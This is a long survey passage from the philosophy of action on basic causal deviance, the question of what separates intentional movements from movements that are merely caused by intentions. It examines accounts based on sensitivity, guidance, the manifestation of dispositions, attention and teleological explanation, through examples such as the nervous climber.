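Some acts are too quick for feedback. A pianist in a fast passage may have left a key before any sensation from her finger could change how she struck it. If intentional action always required correction along the way, she would not be playing those notes intentionally. Bishop avoids this result because his requirement applies only if the mechanism involves feedback. The pianist's keystroke can still be sensitive to what she intends, since she would have struck a different key if she had intended a different note.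 It can also be sensitive to circumstances she takes into account beforehand, such as how stiff the keys are. But once her finger is moving, it is too late to adapt to anything new, so how much sensitivity to circumstances an account may demand has to depend on how long the act lasts.

*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* offers a counterexample to Bishop's definition. An agent tries to control her movements by watching them in mirrors that show her false images. (In 1963 T. I. Nielsen showed people a hand that moved exactly as theirs did, and they took it for their own.) The paper argues that if her body happens to move as she intends, the match is accidental, even though her intention caused the movement, the mechanism is sensitive, and the feedback goes to her brain.

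All of this probably cannot be true at once. If her hand would have followed whatever intention she formed, the match is no accident, and she moves it on purpose while looking at something else. Otherwise, the mechanism is not sensitive to what she intends.

In a harder version of the case, the false image is correct by luck. Her hand drifts three centimetres to the left, the hand she sees happens to do the same, and she corrects her movement by the right amount. Bishop could require the feedback to come from the movement itself. But as the paper observes, this raises familiar problems about deviance in knowledge, such as Lewis's matching hallucination, so we would need to say what makes feedback come from a movement in the right way.

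The same paper finds that Bishop's account does not settle whether the intention that starts a movement also regulates it. A servomechanism needs its setting to stay fixed while it works. If the climber's intention to loosen his grip by 50 per cent were replaced halfway through by a new one with the same content, Bishop's account would not explain how the two work together.

### Smith's capacity to be rational

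Michael Smith (2012) adopts Peacocke's condition and looks for what in the agent makes it true. *The Agent's Role in the Causation of Action* reports his example of a pianist who hits a G sharp instead of the G in the score because he wants the audience to think he is extremely nervous. He does this intentionally only if he would have hit the G had he not wanted to seem nervous, and would have hit an F had he believed that an F would produce the effect. If his plan had made him truly nervous and his finger had slipped on to the G sharp, it would presumably have slipped whatever he believed about F.

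Smith therefore requires that the agent would also have acted on his desires and beliefs in "a range of nearby possible worlds" where their contents are slightly different. Smith explains this by the agent's capacity to be *instrumentally rational*, that is, to do what he believes will get him what he wants. The agent must both have this capacity and exercise it. *The Agent's Role* illustrates why with Charles, who wants to lose weight and believes that exercise and a better diet would do it. If Charles never puts the desire and the belief together, he will not act on them.

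This improves on a bare list of what would have happened, because it explains why the pianist would have hit F. It also lets Smith describe the climber more exactly, as a generally rational man who was not exercising his rationality when his hands opened. But "exercising his capacity" may only be another name for moving in the right way. To avoid this, Smith must say what it is to exercise the capacity on a particular occasion, and he does so mainly through the sensitivity condition.

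*The Agent's Role* objects that Smith's account leaves out the agent. It uses a story by the philosopher David Velleman in which a woman meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. His remarks provoke her into increasingly sharp replies, and they part in anger. Later she realises that her grievances had already formed into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made her replies sharp. She may feel that her resentment was speaking and that she had no part in it. Yet she could have been instrumentally rational throughout, and her remarks might have been milder if the resolution had been only to make him apologise.

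Velleman does not regard this as a deviant chain. He thinks the woman's motives work in the normal way but she fails to take full part in what she does. The speaker is choosing words that will hurt, which is quite unlike having one's hands fly open, though Barry is tempted to say that the speaker has lost control. The case may show that people sometimes act without taking full part in what they do, but it does not show that sensitivity fails to separate action from deviance.

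### Causing a movement in virtue of content

In *Bending it Like Beckham*, Schlosser defends a condition he first proposed in 2007, that the agent's mental state must cause and explain the movement *in virtue of its content*. In a deviant case, the mental state causes an intermediate state such as nervousness, which causes the movement. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* quotes Schlosser as saying that nervousness "trivially" does not cause the movement in virtue of content. The intention therefore doesn't either.

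It is less trivial than Schlosser suggests, because people are usually nervous *about* something. The climber is nervous about killing his partner, and his nervousness comes from what he intends. But Schlosser also argues that the content of the climber's reasons does not explain why this type of movement occurred rather than another, and this argument does not depend on whether nervousness has content. Horror at the thought of letting go might just as well have made the climber grip more tightly. The missing explanation of why he moved one way rather than another is close to what Peacocke wanted from his function.

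An obvious objection to Schlosser is that nerve impulses and muscle contractions have no content, yet they come between intention and movement in every action. He replies that they belong to a lower level of explanation. At the level of everyday psychology, an intention to raise an arm causes a single event, the arm's rising. Nervousness belongs to that level too, so it does come between the intention and the movement.

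Torbjörn Tännsjö answers that the problem arises in everyday psychology too. When he kicks a ball, many of his leg movements are not responses to the content of his wish to kick it. Schlosser replies that these movements are parts of the kick, and that no part of an action can be its cause. To refute Schlosser, Tännsjö would need an example of a normal action in which a contentless state comes *between* the intention and the movement, and he has not given one.

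Di Nucci suggests that causalists could concede that lifting one's leg by twelve centimetres is not intentional under that description, although kicking the ball is. But he adds that the kicker, if asked, would probably not deny that he had somehow meant to lift his leg. One way to explain this is Pears's distinction between the *specific* intention to type an S and the *general* intention to make whatever movement will produce one. The kicker could likewise have a general intention to do whatever kicking the ball requires, which would cover how high he lifts his leg even if he hadn't thought about it.

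Schlosser's reply about levels makes another kind of case harder for him, such as the man whose odd nervous system makes his hand jerk whenever he intends to spill a drink. At the level of everyday psychology, there is nothing between his intention and the jerk. If a chain is deviant because it contains a contentless state at that level, he spills the drink intentionally. Schlosser could exclude this case by pointing out that the man's hand would have jerked just as far if he had intended to spill only a drop. That seems the right answer, but it relies on sensitivity to explain what "in virtue of content" means.

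### Reliable nerves and tuned nerves

Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, discusses devices that turn brain signals into commands for a computer. An early draft describes a case in which the user's movements or blinks corrupt the recording, but the device happens to select the command she intended. Yashin called this deviant because the connection between intention and outcome was unstable. A referee, whose report the journal published, objected that reliability is irrelevant. The climber's horror at his own intention could *always* make him drop his partner, the referee wrote, and the chain would still be deviant.

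The referee seems right about reliability, but this does not refute the sensitivity condition. A reliably nervous climber would let go completely every time he intended to. He would also let go completely if he intended only to loosen his grip by 10 per cent, so his movement does not vary with what he intends. The case is therefore a good objection to the view that deviance is a matter of luck or instability, but Peacocke's condition already excludes it.

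A better objection supposes that the climber's dread loosens his grip by 10 per cent when he intends 10, by 50 when he intends 50, and completely when he intends to let go. His grip then loosens by exactly the same amounts as the calm climber's in the table. If his letting go is still not intentional, sensitivity to content is not enough for intentional action.

Bishop can answer that the dread varies only with the content of the climber's intention. If the rope were sticky, dread would open his fingers by the usual amount and his grip would loosen too little. The objector can then stipulate that the dread also responds to circumstances, growing whenever the rope sticks and fading when the grip has loosened far enough. But then the "dread" corrects any difference between what the climber intends and what his hand is doing, as we expect a motor system to do. It is no longer clear that he fails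 to act. Like Chen's painter with Parkinson's disease, he may still act intentionally, even if his way of controlling his hands is odd and unpleasant.

This reply is convincing if the tuning is a settled feature of the climber, but less so if a blow to the head has tuned his nerves by chance for a single second. During that second, his hands would have followed any intention he formed, so he satisfies the sensitivity condition as fully as anyone. Smith might say that such a fluke is not a capacity. But a blind man who recovered his sight by chance for one second would probably see during that second, and it is unclear why acting should need a longer history than seeing. A defender of sensitivity can reasonably say that the climber acts during that second, though some will find this hard to accept.

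### Interveners who never intervene

The calm climber intends to let go completely, and his hands open in the normal way. Suppose that, without his knowledge, someone is watching with a device that can force his hands open. This person would have used it to make him let go completely if he had intended to loosen his grip by only 10 or 50 per cent. In fact the device stays off, and the climber surely lets go on purpose, because nobody interfered with him. Yet however much he had intended to loosen his grip, he would have let go completely, just like the nervous climber.

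Di Nucci considers a similar bystander, an invisible superhero who would have corrected Ian's shot at Jen if it had been inaccurate but did not need to. Di Nucci thinks Ian may well have killed her intentionally. If that is right, knowing what would have happened if someone had intended something else is not enough to tell us whether he acted.

The test can also go wrong in the opposite direction, by passing a deviant case. The table assumes that the nervous climber has already lost his nerve. But if he had intended to loosen his grip by only 10 per cent, which would not have killed anyone, he might have stayed calm and done so. The same may be true of 50 per cent. If so, what he would have done matches what he would have intended in every row, even though he actually lost control of his hands.

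Peacocke's wording avoids both mistakes. In the passage that *The Agent's Role* quotes, he asks what would be true in other cases "given the same principle of explanation". The principle that explains why the calm climber's hands opened concerns his motor system, not the device, and by that principle an intention to loosen his grip by 10 per cent loosens it by 10 per cent. The nervous climber's hands opened because of what panic does to a grip, and by that principle his grip gives way completely whatever he intends. We therefore have to keep fixed the process that actually moved the agent's hands and ask how that process would have responded to other intentions. Smith's talk of nearby possible worlds needs the same restriction.

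The restriction creates a problem, because we can describe any process in more than one way. "Panic opened his hands" describes a process that does not vary with the intention. "His intention affected his nervous system, which moved his hands" describes the same events but covers both panic and normal motor control, and a process of this wider kind does vary with the intention across occasions. Peacocke needs the first description. He can say that it better explains why the climber's hands opened, and in this case that is surely true. It is much harder to say which description explains best for the climber whose nerves are tuned for a second.

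### How much variation is enough

Every account of this kind needs to say how many different intentions the movement must be able to follow. Suppose it needs to follow only two, letting go and holding on. The nervous climber's movement then meets the requirement, because he would have held on if he had calmly intended to. This is true even if we keep his tendency to panic fixed, as long as only intentions to let go make him panic.

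Taken literally, Smith's "ever-so-slightly different contents" do not exclude the nervous climber either. Suppose that even a calm person's grip may differ from what he intends by five percentage points. The nervous climber intends to loosen his grip by 100 per cent. If he had intended to loosen it by 97 per cent, it would still have loosened by 100, an error within the margin we allow a calm person. To tell the nervous climber from the calm one, we have to consider intentions that differ by more than this margin.

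If we widen the range too far, however, nobody counts as acting intentionally. No one can loosen a grip by exactly 37.4 per cent, and an ordinary pianist cannot play every passage she can imagine. Schlosser considers a footballer who has practised for years to "bend it like Beckham" (curve the ball in flight). Her movement includes adjustments that she would not have made if she had merely intended to kick the ball, but she often fails to bend it. As Schlosser says, the mechanisms that underlie her control also limit it. The range should therefore cover what the agent can do, with some allowance for error.

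This leaves the range vague, but that is not a serious objection in itself. The word "intentionally" may be vague too, and the nervous climber is not close to a borderline case, because how far his hands open does not depend on his intention at all. The proposal has a more serious problem with agents who can do very little.

Imagine a climber with an artificial hand that can only be fully closed or fully open. He intends to let go, and it opens. It would also have opened fully if he had tried to loosen his grip by 10 or 50 per cent. The process that moves his hand gives 100 per cent in every row of the table, even when we keep it fixed, yet he lets go on purpose. We could count only the intentions he can carry out, which are to hold on and to let go. But if we judge by what a climber can do at the time, the nervous climber may pass the test too, because he can't loosen his grip by 10 per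 cent while he is panicking.

To exclude him, a defender of sensitivity has to count what the man can do when calm and say that panic stopped him from using this ability. The artificial hand does not stop its owner from using an ability, because opening completely is all it can do. This distinction seems right, but it depends on what each man is able to do and whether he was using that ability when his hand opened, not on how his movements vary with his intentions.

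## The proposals from guidance, control and the exercise of an ability

The man with the artificial hand is using the one ability it gives him, while the panicking climber has a finer ability but isn't using it. Several philosophers have tried to base an account of action on this difference. Some say that a person acts when she guides or controls her movement while making it, and others that she acts when the movement exercises an ability or manifests a disposition. None of these terms helps explain action if it only means "does intentionally", so the success of these accounts depends largely on how else the terms can be explained.

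### Frankfurt's driver

Harry Frankfurt, who invented the example of the man at the party, rejected causal theories of action in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He argued that whatever mental states a theory requires before a movement could also produce a mere tremble, so nothing that comes before a movement can make it an action. In a passage that Di Nucci quotes, he says that whether movements are an action depends on whether they "as they occur are under the person's guidance".

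The argument shows only that a list of antecedents is not enough. Guidance might still need mental causes, and some of Frankfurt's readers think it does.

Frankfurt calls behaviour *purposive* when something would correct its course if anything interfered, and whatever explains the interference would not also explain the correction. If a swirling wind blows a falling leaf off its path and then back again, the leaf's return isn't purposive, because the same swirl explains both. A pupil's adjustments to changing light are purposive, but they aren't actions, because a mechanism in the eye makes them without the person's involvement. On his account, a movement is an action only if the person guides it.

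Frankfurt's main example is a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the driver still guides the car, because he is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. Guidance therefore requires a readiness to make corrections, even if none are made.

In Keil's version, the climber intends to let go immediately, then panics. He may be just as satisfied as the driver, since his hands are doing what he intended. But if he changed his mind halfway, he could not stop his fingers from opening.

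Suppose instead that nerves make his fingers start to open, he notices that he could still clench them, and he lets them go on opening because that suits him. On Frankfurt's account, this man is like the driver, with nerves in place of gravity. That seems right. He dropped his partner on purpose, even if it is more natural to say that he let his hand open than that he opened it. A condition on how the movement began, such as Brand's, would wrongly imply that the drop was unintentional.

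The hidden device that would have forced the calm climber's hands open is a harder case for Frankfurt's account. If the climber had tried to stop halfway, the device would have opened his hands anyway, so he could not have intervened effectively. By Frankfurt's test he did not guide his hands, yet he surely let go on purpose. Di Nucci raises a similar problem in another paper, "Frankfurt versus Frankfurt". In 1969 Frankfurt had argued that someone can be responsible for what he does even if a bystander would have made him do it had he been about to do anything else. Di Nucci argues that this is incompatible with the guidance account, which makes what would have happened otherwise relevant to whether the person acts at all. A defender could borrow Peacocke's restriction and ask only whether the climber could have corrected the process that actually moved his hands. The device would then be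 irrelevant, because it played no part in that process.

### Guidance with and without mental causes

Kieran Setiya combines guidance with causalism. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that a person who does something intentionally wants to do it, and that this desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour towards its object". He adds that this condition is not met in Davidson's example. But "continues to guide" has to mean more than "continues to cause", because the climber's desire might keep frightening him for as long as his hands are opening. The natural addition is that the desire also sustains some readiness to correct the movement.

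Di Nucci explains action by guidance rather than by mental causes. He accepts that people have intentions and desires, and that these may even play some causal role, but he denies that being caused by a mental state with the right content is what makes a movement an action. He argues that deviant cases trouble people because the agent in them lacks control. If control is necessary for action, a theory based only on causal history must be false. He admits that this is too quick, since causalists may have another way to account for the intuition. They can say that control itself consists in being moved by one's intentions in a certain way, and so agree that it is necessary.

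Mele replied to Frankfurt in 1997 that the driver, whom he calls Al, could not be satisfied with the car's motion unless he had some desire or intention about it. It is natural to say that Al coasts *because* he wants to, and to take this "because" causally. If he had not wanted to coast, he would normally not have done so.

Di Nucci replies that Mele needed to show that we must credit Al with an intention to coast, but showed only that we may. Al may intend only to get home. He does not intend *not* to coast, but the absence of an intention is not a mental state, so the causalist can't use it as a cause. Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions. Sartorio argues that a bystander who watches a child drown fails to jump in because he did not form an intention to jump, not because he formed an intention to stay put. If coasting is an omission, the explanation for Al's not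 braking might likewise be that he did not form an intention to brake.

The first answer is only partly successful. Wanting to get home is a mental state, and Al's readiness to brake seems to depend on it. If he wanted nothing, it is hard to see what would count as the car going wrong. Di Nucci objects that such a general intention is no use to a causalist, because on Davidson's theory the agent's belief must be about the very act it explains. But the causalist need only add that Al believes coasting will get him home. The argument about omissions doesn't extend to Melden's driver, who puts his arm out to signal. Mele therefore seems to be right about ordinary acts, if we take him to claim only that guidance depends on *some* mental state, not on an intention about each thing guided.

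### The pigs and the bicycle

Di Nucci thinks lack of control explains the case of the pigs too, since the gunman cannot control a stampede. But nobody can control a bullet once it has left the gun, and people do kill intentionally with bullets. A referee asked Di Nucci about a related case in which the killer *plans* to use the pigs. He replies that, on the usual accounts, a person cannot intend what she believes she won't achieve. A beginner golfer who hits a hole-in-one did not do it intentionally, and a killer who relies on wild pigs may not kill intentionally either.

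This reply deals with long shots, but not with a hunter who has driven pigs down the same gully a hundred times and knows exactly where they will run. Once they are running, he has no more control over them than over a bullet, yet if he uses them to kill someone, he kills intentionally. Any control he has over the death comes before the pigs start running, from his ability to pick a means that will work. Guidance of a movement while it happens is therefore an answer to basic deviance, but deviance in the movement's consequences needs a different answer.

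In another case, the agent never loses control. Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, imagines a man with a half-hearted intention to go cycling in the summer. He mentions it to an acquaintance, who responds by describing the troubles of the local bicycle shop, and the man buys a bicycle out of sympathy for the owner. His intention to go cycling caused the purchase, and the purchase serves that intention, but he did not buy the bicycle in order to go cycling.

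In this case the chain becomes deviant between one of his reasons and his decision, before anything that guidance could affect. Guidance doesn't distinguish Larry's reasons either, because he guides his steps to Gus's shop equally well whether he goes for the haircut or the soda. Di Nucci more or less accepts this. He thinks causalism ran into trouble by trying to define intentional action and explain it by reasons at the same time. Separating the two tasks is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Davidson's challenge.

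### Acting as the manifestation of a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. McKitrick's *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (1999) gives the usual vocabulary. A glass's fragility is a disposition, shattering is its *manifestation*, and being struck is the *circumstance of manifestation*. The properties of the glass that cause it to shatter when struck are the disposition's *causal basis*.

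John Hyman treats desires as dispositions in *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) and in a later book. To want a haircut is, among other things, to be disposed to do what one thinks will get one a haircut, and Larry's trip manifests that disposition. A disposition can also lead to the same kind of effect without being manifested in it. In an example of Hyman's that Schroeder quotes, a man takes a sleeping drug before driving, becomes drowsy, crashes the car and is knocked unconscious. The drug is disposed to make people unconscious, but it made him unconscious only by way of the crash.

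Hyman's view leads to the same diagnosis of the climber case. The climber's desire disposed him to loosen his hold and caused his hold to loosen, but the loosening was a side effect of the desire and manifested his tendency to panic. Hyman's view also covers the bicycle case, which is an advantage over guidance. The man's purchase manifested his sympathy and not his wish to go cycling.

Rowland Stout reaches a similar position from a different view of causation. Stout (2002), in *The right structure for a causal theory of action*, argues that we should understand causation by how something comes about, which means placing it within a certain process, rather than by what brings it about. Stout (2007), in *Two ways to understand causality in agency*, takes his model of such processes from Aristotle, who thought of the building of a house as a capacity at work for as long as the building goes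 on. Suppose the builder's scaffolding collapses and happens to knock the last bricks into place. The builder's work led to the finished wall, but the fall of the bricks was not part of his building it. In the same way, a deviant chain may begin with the agent's capacity to act for reasons and continue as a process of another kind. The calm climber and the nervous one can both start with the intention and end with the open hand, but on Stout's view different processes connect these events.

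Dispositions also help with cases involving interveners. A glass can be fragile even if it would not break if struck, because an attached device would toughen it the instant anything touched it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis rejects the "simple conditional analysis", on which a thing is fragile just if it would break if struck, and credits the refutation to C. B. Martin. Similarly, the climber under the hidden device can have and exercise the ability to control his grip, although any attempt to stop halfway would have failed. On this view, facts about what would have happened are usually good evidence of an ability, but the ability does not consist in them.

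### A glass that breaks in the wrong way

The distinction between causing and manifesting also applies to inanimate objects. Suppose a woman owns a wine glass so delicate that she is afraid to wash it. Its fragility annoys her more and more, until one day she smashes it with a sledgehammer. The glass's fragility caused it to break, but the breaking did not manifest that fragility, because the sledgehammer would have smashed a thick tumbler too. If she had instead broken the glass by tapping it with a spoon, its fragility would have contributed both by annoying her and by making the glass break under a light tap, and the breaking would have manifested it.

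A chain like this can be deviant even when no one is annoyed, so the owner's annoyance isn't what makes it deviant. A machine in a glassworks could measure each glass and send the thin ones to a crusher strong enough to flatten a brick. The glasses' fragility would then cause them to break, but their breaking would not manifest that fragility.

Hyman concludes that deviance is no special objection to causalism. The climber case doesn't show that desires play no part in causing actions, just as the crusher case doesn't show that fragility plays no part in causing breakages. Schroeder agrees that an indirect cause is still a cause, but says the issue was whether "because" in "he did it because he wanted to" expresses causation and nothing more.

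We can at least say what the right way is for the glass. A light blow strains the surface, a tiny flaw opens and a crack runs through the thin wall. This description doesn't use the word "manifest", and it doesn't fit the crusher, which works differently. Schroeder points out that we can't give such a description for psychological dispositions, because we have no idea what the material basis of politeness or stinginess is.

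He also thinks that calling a desire a disposition often explains nothing. If a very stingy man one day gives a beggar £50, saying that he was disposed to be generous for two minutes only redescribes the gift. But a brief disposition can explain something. A hot glass plunged into cold water may be about to crack for only a few seconds, and the strain in it explains why a touch then breaks it. We can detect that strain without waiting for the glass to break, whereas we often credit someone like the stingy man with a desire solely because of what he did. This lack of independent evidence is a better objection than the short duration, though it doesn't apply to desires we can detect in other ways.

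Schroeder's remaining worry is that we could never tell which desire an act manifests. Someone may want equally to go cycling, to help the shop and to impress the neighbours, and introspection won't reveal which of these desires led him to buy the bicycle. But an account of acting for a reason doesn't have to supply a way of finding out. Davidson's poisoner can be wrong about his own motive, and we can explain what he is wrong about without giving him a way to check.

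### Attention and flexible control

If the trouble with "manifests" is that nobody has described the normal route from intention to movement, cognitive science may be able to describe it. In *Experts and Deviants*, Wu starts from what he calls the Many-Many Problem. Someone looking round a room sees many things she could act on, and she could respond to each in many ways. To act, she has to link one of the things she sees to one response. Wu thinks of an intention as a standing state that makes some of these links more likely than others. Part of its role is to direct attention, by which Wu means selecting something one perceives in order to act on it.

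He supports this with a study by Alfred Yarbus (1967), who gave people different tasks while they looked at the same painting. Their eyes lingered on the figures when they had to remember the clothes, on the objects when they had to remember the objects, and on the faces when they had to guess how long a man in the picture had been away. They intended to do the task but didn't intend each eye movement. The study is good evidence that intentions shape attention in ordinary action, but it doesn't bear directly on deviance, since none of these people acted through a deviant causal chain.

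Wu says that Chisholm's nephew lacks the link between intention and attention. To run his uncle over intentionally, the nephew would normally have to attend to where his uncle is and steer accordingly. The climber needs no such target outside his body, but Wu argues that even relaxing one's hand requires selecting the hand from among the parts of the body one could move, along with information about its present position. When panic opens the climber's fingers, his intention does not direct this selection. Wu grants that many people will not want to call the selection "attention", but says his account needs only the selection.

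Wu also considers a nephew whose attention is caught by a man in a brightly coloured fur coat. The nephew automatically steers where he is looking and kills the man, who is his uncle. Wu excludes this case because the coat, not the intention, drew the nephew's attention. But suppose there is no coat, and the nephew's mind is so fixed on killing his uncle that he spots him at once in a crowd. His hands then steer where he looks before he has decided anything. His intention directed his attention, and his attention directed the car, yet he did not run his uncle over on purpose. Wu can reply that the intention must select the response as well as the target, and that here the response came from a quirk of his driving. This is plausible, but it relies on the word "appropriate" in Wu's condition, which requires the intention to direct "appropriate attention-mediated coupling". Wu introduced attention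 to spell out what an "appropriate causal role" is, so his account still uses the term it was meant to explain.

Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, approaches control through its results. A good basketball player makes the same shot again and again, from slightly different positions and when slightly tired. To have control, for Shepherd, is to be able to bring one's behaviour into line with a plan repeatedly and flexibly, across a suitable range of circumstances. He then defines non-deviant causation. A plan causes an agent's behaviour non-deviantly if and only if:

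1. the behaviour matches the plan to a degree that is fairly normal for this agent in circumstances like these;
2. the causal route that produced the behaviour leads often enough to that degree of match in such circumstances; and
3. the plan is among the causes of the behaviour.

"Circumstances like these" start from the actual situation, including how anxious or tired the agent is, and then vary in how things might have gone. Shepherd's example of deviance comes from his last school basketball game. An opponent, surprised and nervous, jumped with his back to the basket and flipped the ball up. It landed on the rim, spinning wildly, and slowly rolled in. Shots like that rarely go in, so the second condition is not met.

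A climber whose horror *always* opens his hands is a harder case. He plans to let go completely, and his panic makes him do exactly that every time. He may seem to satisfy the definition, because it keeps the plan fixed and counts his present anxiety among the circumstances. Shepherd's word "flexibly" suggests the reply that the range of circumstances should include some in which letting go takes a different movement, as when the rope has looped round the climber's thumb. Panic would then leave his partner hanging, while a man in control would free his thumb. On this reading, the nervous climber lacks a causal route that would still carry out his plan if the situation changed. But his rope is ordinary, and if few of the situations we include involve tangled or sticky ropes, the panic still succeeds "often enough". It would be safer to vary the plan as well as the circumstances, as Peacocke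 did.

Shepherd's definition also does not address the man who buys the bicycle. Shepherd says he does not mean it to cover *tertiary* deviance, Mele's term for deviance in the history of the mental state itself.

### Explanations or new names

An account of deviance would explain very little if "guides" and "manifests" only meant "causes in the right way". It would be like the medical student's explanation in Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire* that opium makes people sleep because it has a *virtus dormitiva*, a power to make people sleep. One way to check an account for this problem is to ask whether we could apply its key word to a new case before deciding whether the person in it acted intentionally.

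Frankfurt's appeal to guidance works well at first, because we can ask whether the climber could have stopped his hands before we decide whether he let go on purpose. The difficulty is the requirement that the guidance be the person's own. Di Nucci recognizes that if control is something we do, an account of action in terms of control is circular. He avoids this by treating guidance as a passive form of control, which the driver has even while he does nothing. But the driver is ready to brake or turn the wheel, and these are actions. If we replace them with small muscle adjustments, which are not actions, we must explain why these belong to the person when the adjustments of his pupils do not.

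Di Nucci answers by suggesting that the ability to intervene be explained in terms of dispositions. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, looks to psychological research for an account of what it is for guidance to come from the individual. Shepherd requires that the plan be a state of the agent, such as an intention, rather than of some part of her, such as her early visual system. For now, he relies on an intuitive grasp of this distinction. That is a reasonable place to start, and it is not circular, since we can tell an intention from a state of the visual system without knowing whether the person is acting. But it leaves open which of the processes that serve an intention count as the agent's own.

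Shepherd also answers the charge that dispositions explain nothing. He concedes that it sounds trivial to say that someone has control in certain circumstances because she is disposed to behave in a controlled way in them, and he thinks the complaint is fair if we consider only one set of circumstances. But we can also look at how she behaves with other ropes, in gloves, or when tired, and find that the same few dispositions explain her behaviour in all these cases, so using them to explain her steadiness on this rope is not trivial.

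Hyman replies to Molière that explanations of this kind differ in how much they exclude. "Lead is poisonous because it is a neurotoxin" is more informative than the student's answer, because there are many other ways to be poisonous. Schroeder answers that this is still not a causal explanation, since being a neurotoxin is one way of being poisonous. He is right, but a chemist can still learn from the statement where to look. It is informative in the same modest way to say that the climber's hands opened without his exercising his ability to control them. This excludes the panicked loosening from action and directs us to the role his intention played while his fingers moved.

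Perhaps the defenders' best reply is that "manifests" is a general term, not one special to action. Sosa (2015), in *On Metaphysical Analysis*, offers a single solution for deviance in action, perception and knowledge, and considers a view of knowledge as belief that is correct through competence and not through luck. Someone who sees the difference between a glass that cracks when tapped and one that is crushed in a machine understands what it is to manifest a disposition without needing the idea of intention, so using that notion to define action is not circular. The notion also answers the earlier worry about solutions that work only for cases like trembling hands, since a hallucination that happens to match the scene is not an exercise of sight, and a conclusion reached out of fright is not an exercise of reasoning.

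## The teleological alternative: explaining action by its goal

Larry went to Gus's shop in order to get a haircut. Most of the accounts discussed so far take this to mean that his wanting a haircut caused him to go, and then try to say what kind of causing it was. Two American philosophers, George Wilson and Scott Sehon, think the first step is a mistake. In their view, the sentence tells us what Larry was aiming at when he went, not what caused him to go. If they are right, nobody has to find the "right way" for a desire to cause a movement, because we don't cite causes when we explain actions by their reasons.

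### Goals in place of causes

A teleological explanation explains behaviour by its goal. *Teleological Realism*, Walden's review of Sehon's 2005 book of the same name, uses the example of Homer's Telemachus, who travelled to Sparta in order to find his father. We could also say that he went because he wanted to find his father, which closely resembles saying that a dam burst because of heavy rain. Causalists conclude that the desire caused the trip, as the rain caused the burst. Sehon thinks the sentence about Telemachus explains the trip by the state of affairs he was trying to bring about.

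Causalists accept the phrase "in order to" and think they can define it in causal terms. *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values* (Löhrer 2016) attributes to Mele the definition that an agent does something in order to achieve a goal if and only if her desire for the goal, and her belief that doing this will achieve it, cause her to do it. This is more or less the simple causal theory, and the climber is a counterexample to it. Sehon rejects the definition, claiming that a teleological explanation is not a causal claim and that no causal claim, however elaborate, is equivalent to one.

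Sehon does not deny that movements have causes. When a woman walks to the cooler to get a beer, he supposes that some stimulus set off events in her brain and nervous system, and that these made her legs move. But that is a physiological explanation, and her goal explains the walk in a different way. Wilson is more cautious. According to Capraru's *Why are people often rational?*, Wilson leaves open the possibility that our reasons cause our actions, and mainly denies that this is what we mean when we explain an action by a reason.

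Wilson suggests that an act is linked to a desire by being done "for the purpose of satisfying" it, rather than by being caused by it. Speaks (2004) points out in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* that Davidson could accept this phrase and define it causally. But Wilson adds that to do one thing in order to achieve another is, roughly, to intend *of this very act* that it achieve the other. Larry intends of his walk to Gus's that it get him a haircut. He also believes that people can get cream soda by going there, but that general belief isn't about any particular walk, and he doesn't intend of this walk that it get him soda. Since the intention already refers to the particular act, Wilson doesn't need a cause to connect the two.

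This deals with Larry, and it seems to deal with Davidson's climber too. Barry observes that when Robyn's hand shakes with nerves and the cat jumps off the windowsill, it is doubtful that she intends of *that shaking* that it should move the cat. The climber likewise has no intention about the loosening of his grip. But suppose he has decided to let go, then panics, sees his fingers opening and thinks, "Good, this will do it." He now intends of this very movement that it rid him of his partner, although he could not stop it if he tried. Wilson can answer that an agent must also consciously *direct* the movement at his goal, and that this man only welcomes it. That is surely right about him, but it relies on the difference between directing a movement and welcoming it, which is what we wanted to understand.

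### How to find an agent's goal

Sehon has more to say about how we tell what someone is aiming at. He starts from Davidson's idea that we can't interpret people at all unless we assume that they are, for the most part, rational. From this he derives two instructions for anyone who wants to explain a piece of behaviour:

1. Find a goal for which the behaviour was the most appropriate means.
2. Find the most valuable goal at which the agent could have been aiming.

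How well an action serves a goal, and how valuable that goal is, must both be judged in light of the agent's circumstances and her other beliefs and desires. Telemachus believed that Menelaus, who lived in Sparta, was the last person to have seen his father, so going there was a sensible way to look for him. He might also have wanted a feast without his mother's suitors or a ride in a splendid chariot, which the journey would also have given him. But affairs at the palace were desperate, and his father's return mattered far more to him, so we should take finding his father to be the goal of the journey.

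Sehon uses the same principles to decide what counts as an agent. Stoutland reports in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* that Sehon thinks a heat-seeking missile turns north without aiming at anything. Sehon says the same of a wasp, since we can explain everything it does by its evolutionary niche. He is more willing to count cats as agents, because their behaviour is rich enough for us to say what is valuable from a cat's point of view, such as eating or going outside.

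The instruction about value can give the wrong answer. If Davidson's poisoner regards mercy as much the better of his two aims, we would have to conclude that he acted from mercy, but he may have acted from the other motive. Capraru makes a similar objection to theories on which the reason for an action is always the one that makes most sense of it. He imagines eating a whole meringue pie when short of sleep, though he had meant to share it with his guests. According to the review of Sehon's 2016 book *Free Will and Action Explanation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sehon accepts that behaviour is less of an action the less sense it makes given the agent's goals. That is hard to believe in this case, because Capraru would have eaten the pie just as intentionally as he would eat a sensible lunch.

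The two instructions also seem to give the wrong result for the climber. Opening his hands is an excellent way to make himself safe, and if he values his safety more than anything else he could achieve by opening them, both instructions imply that he let go in order to save himself.

Löhrer, who has written on these questions with Sehon, explains how a teleologist can resist. In his example, Sally presses the cancel key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper that is due immediately. Pressing that key was a perfect means of deleting the file. But people who know Sally know the paper mattered to her and that she isn't rash. If we suppose she thought she was saving the file, we can understand her action as a mistake. Löhrer says we should not credit someone with a goal if doing so forces us to revise most of what we believe about her, complicates the story a great deal, or makes her less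 rational overall.

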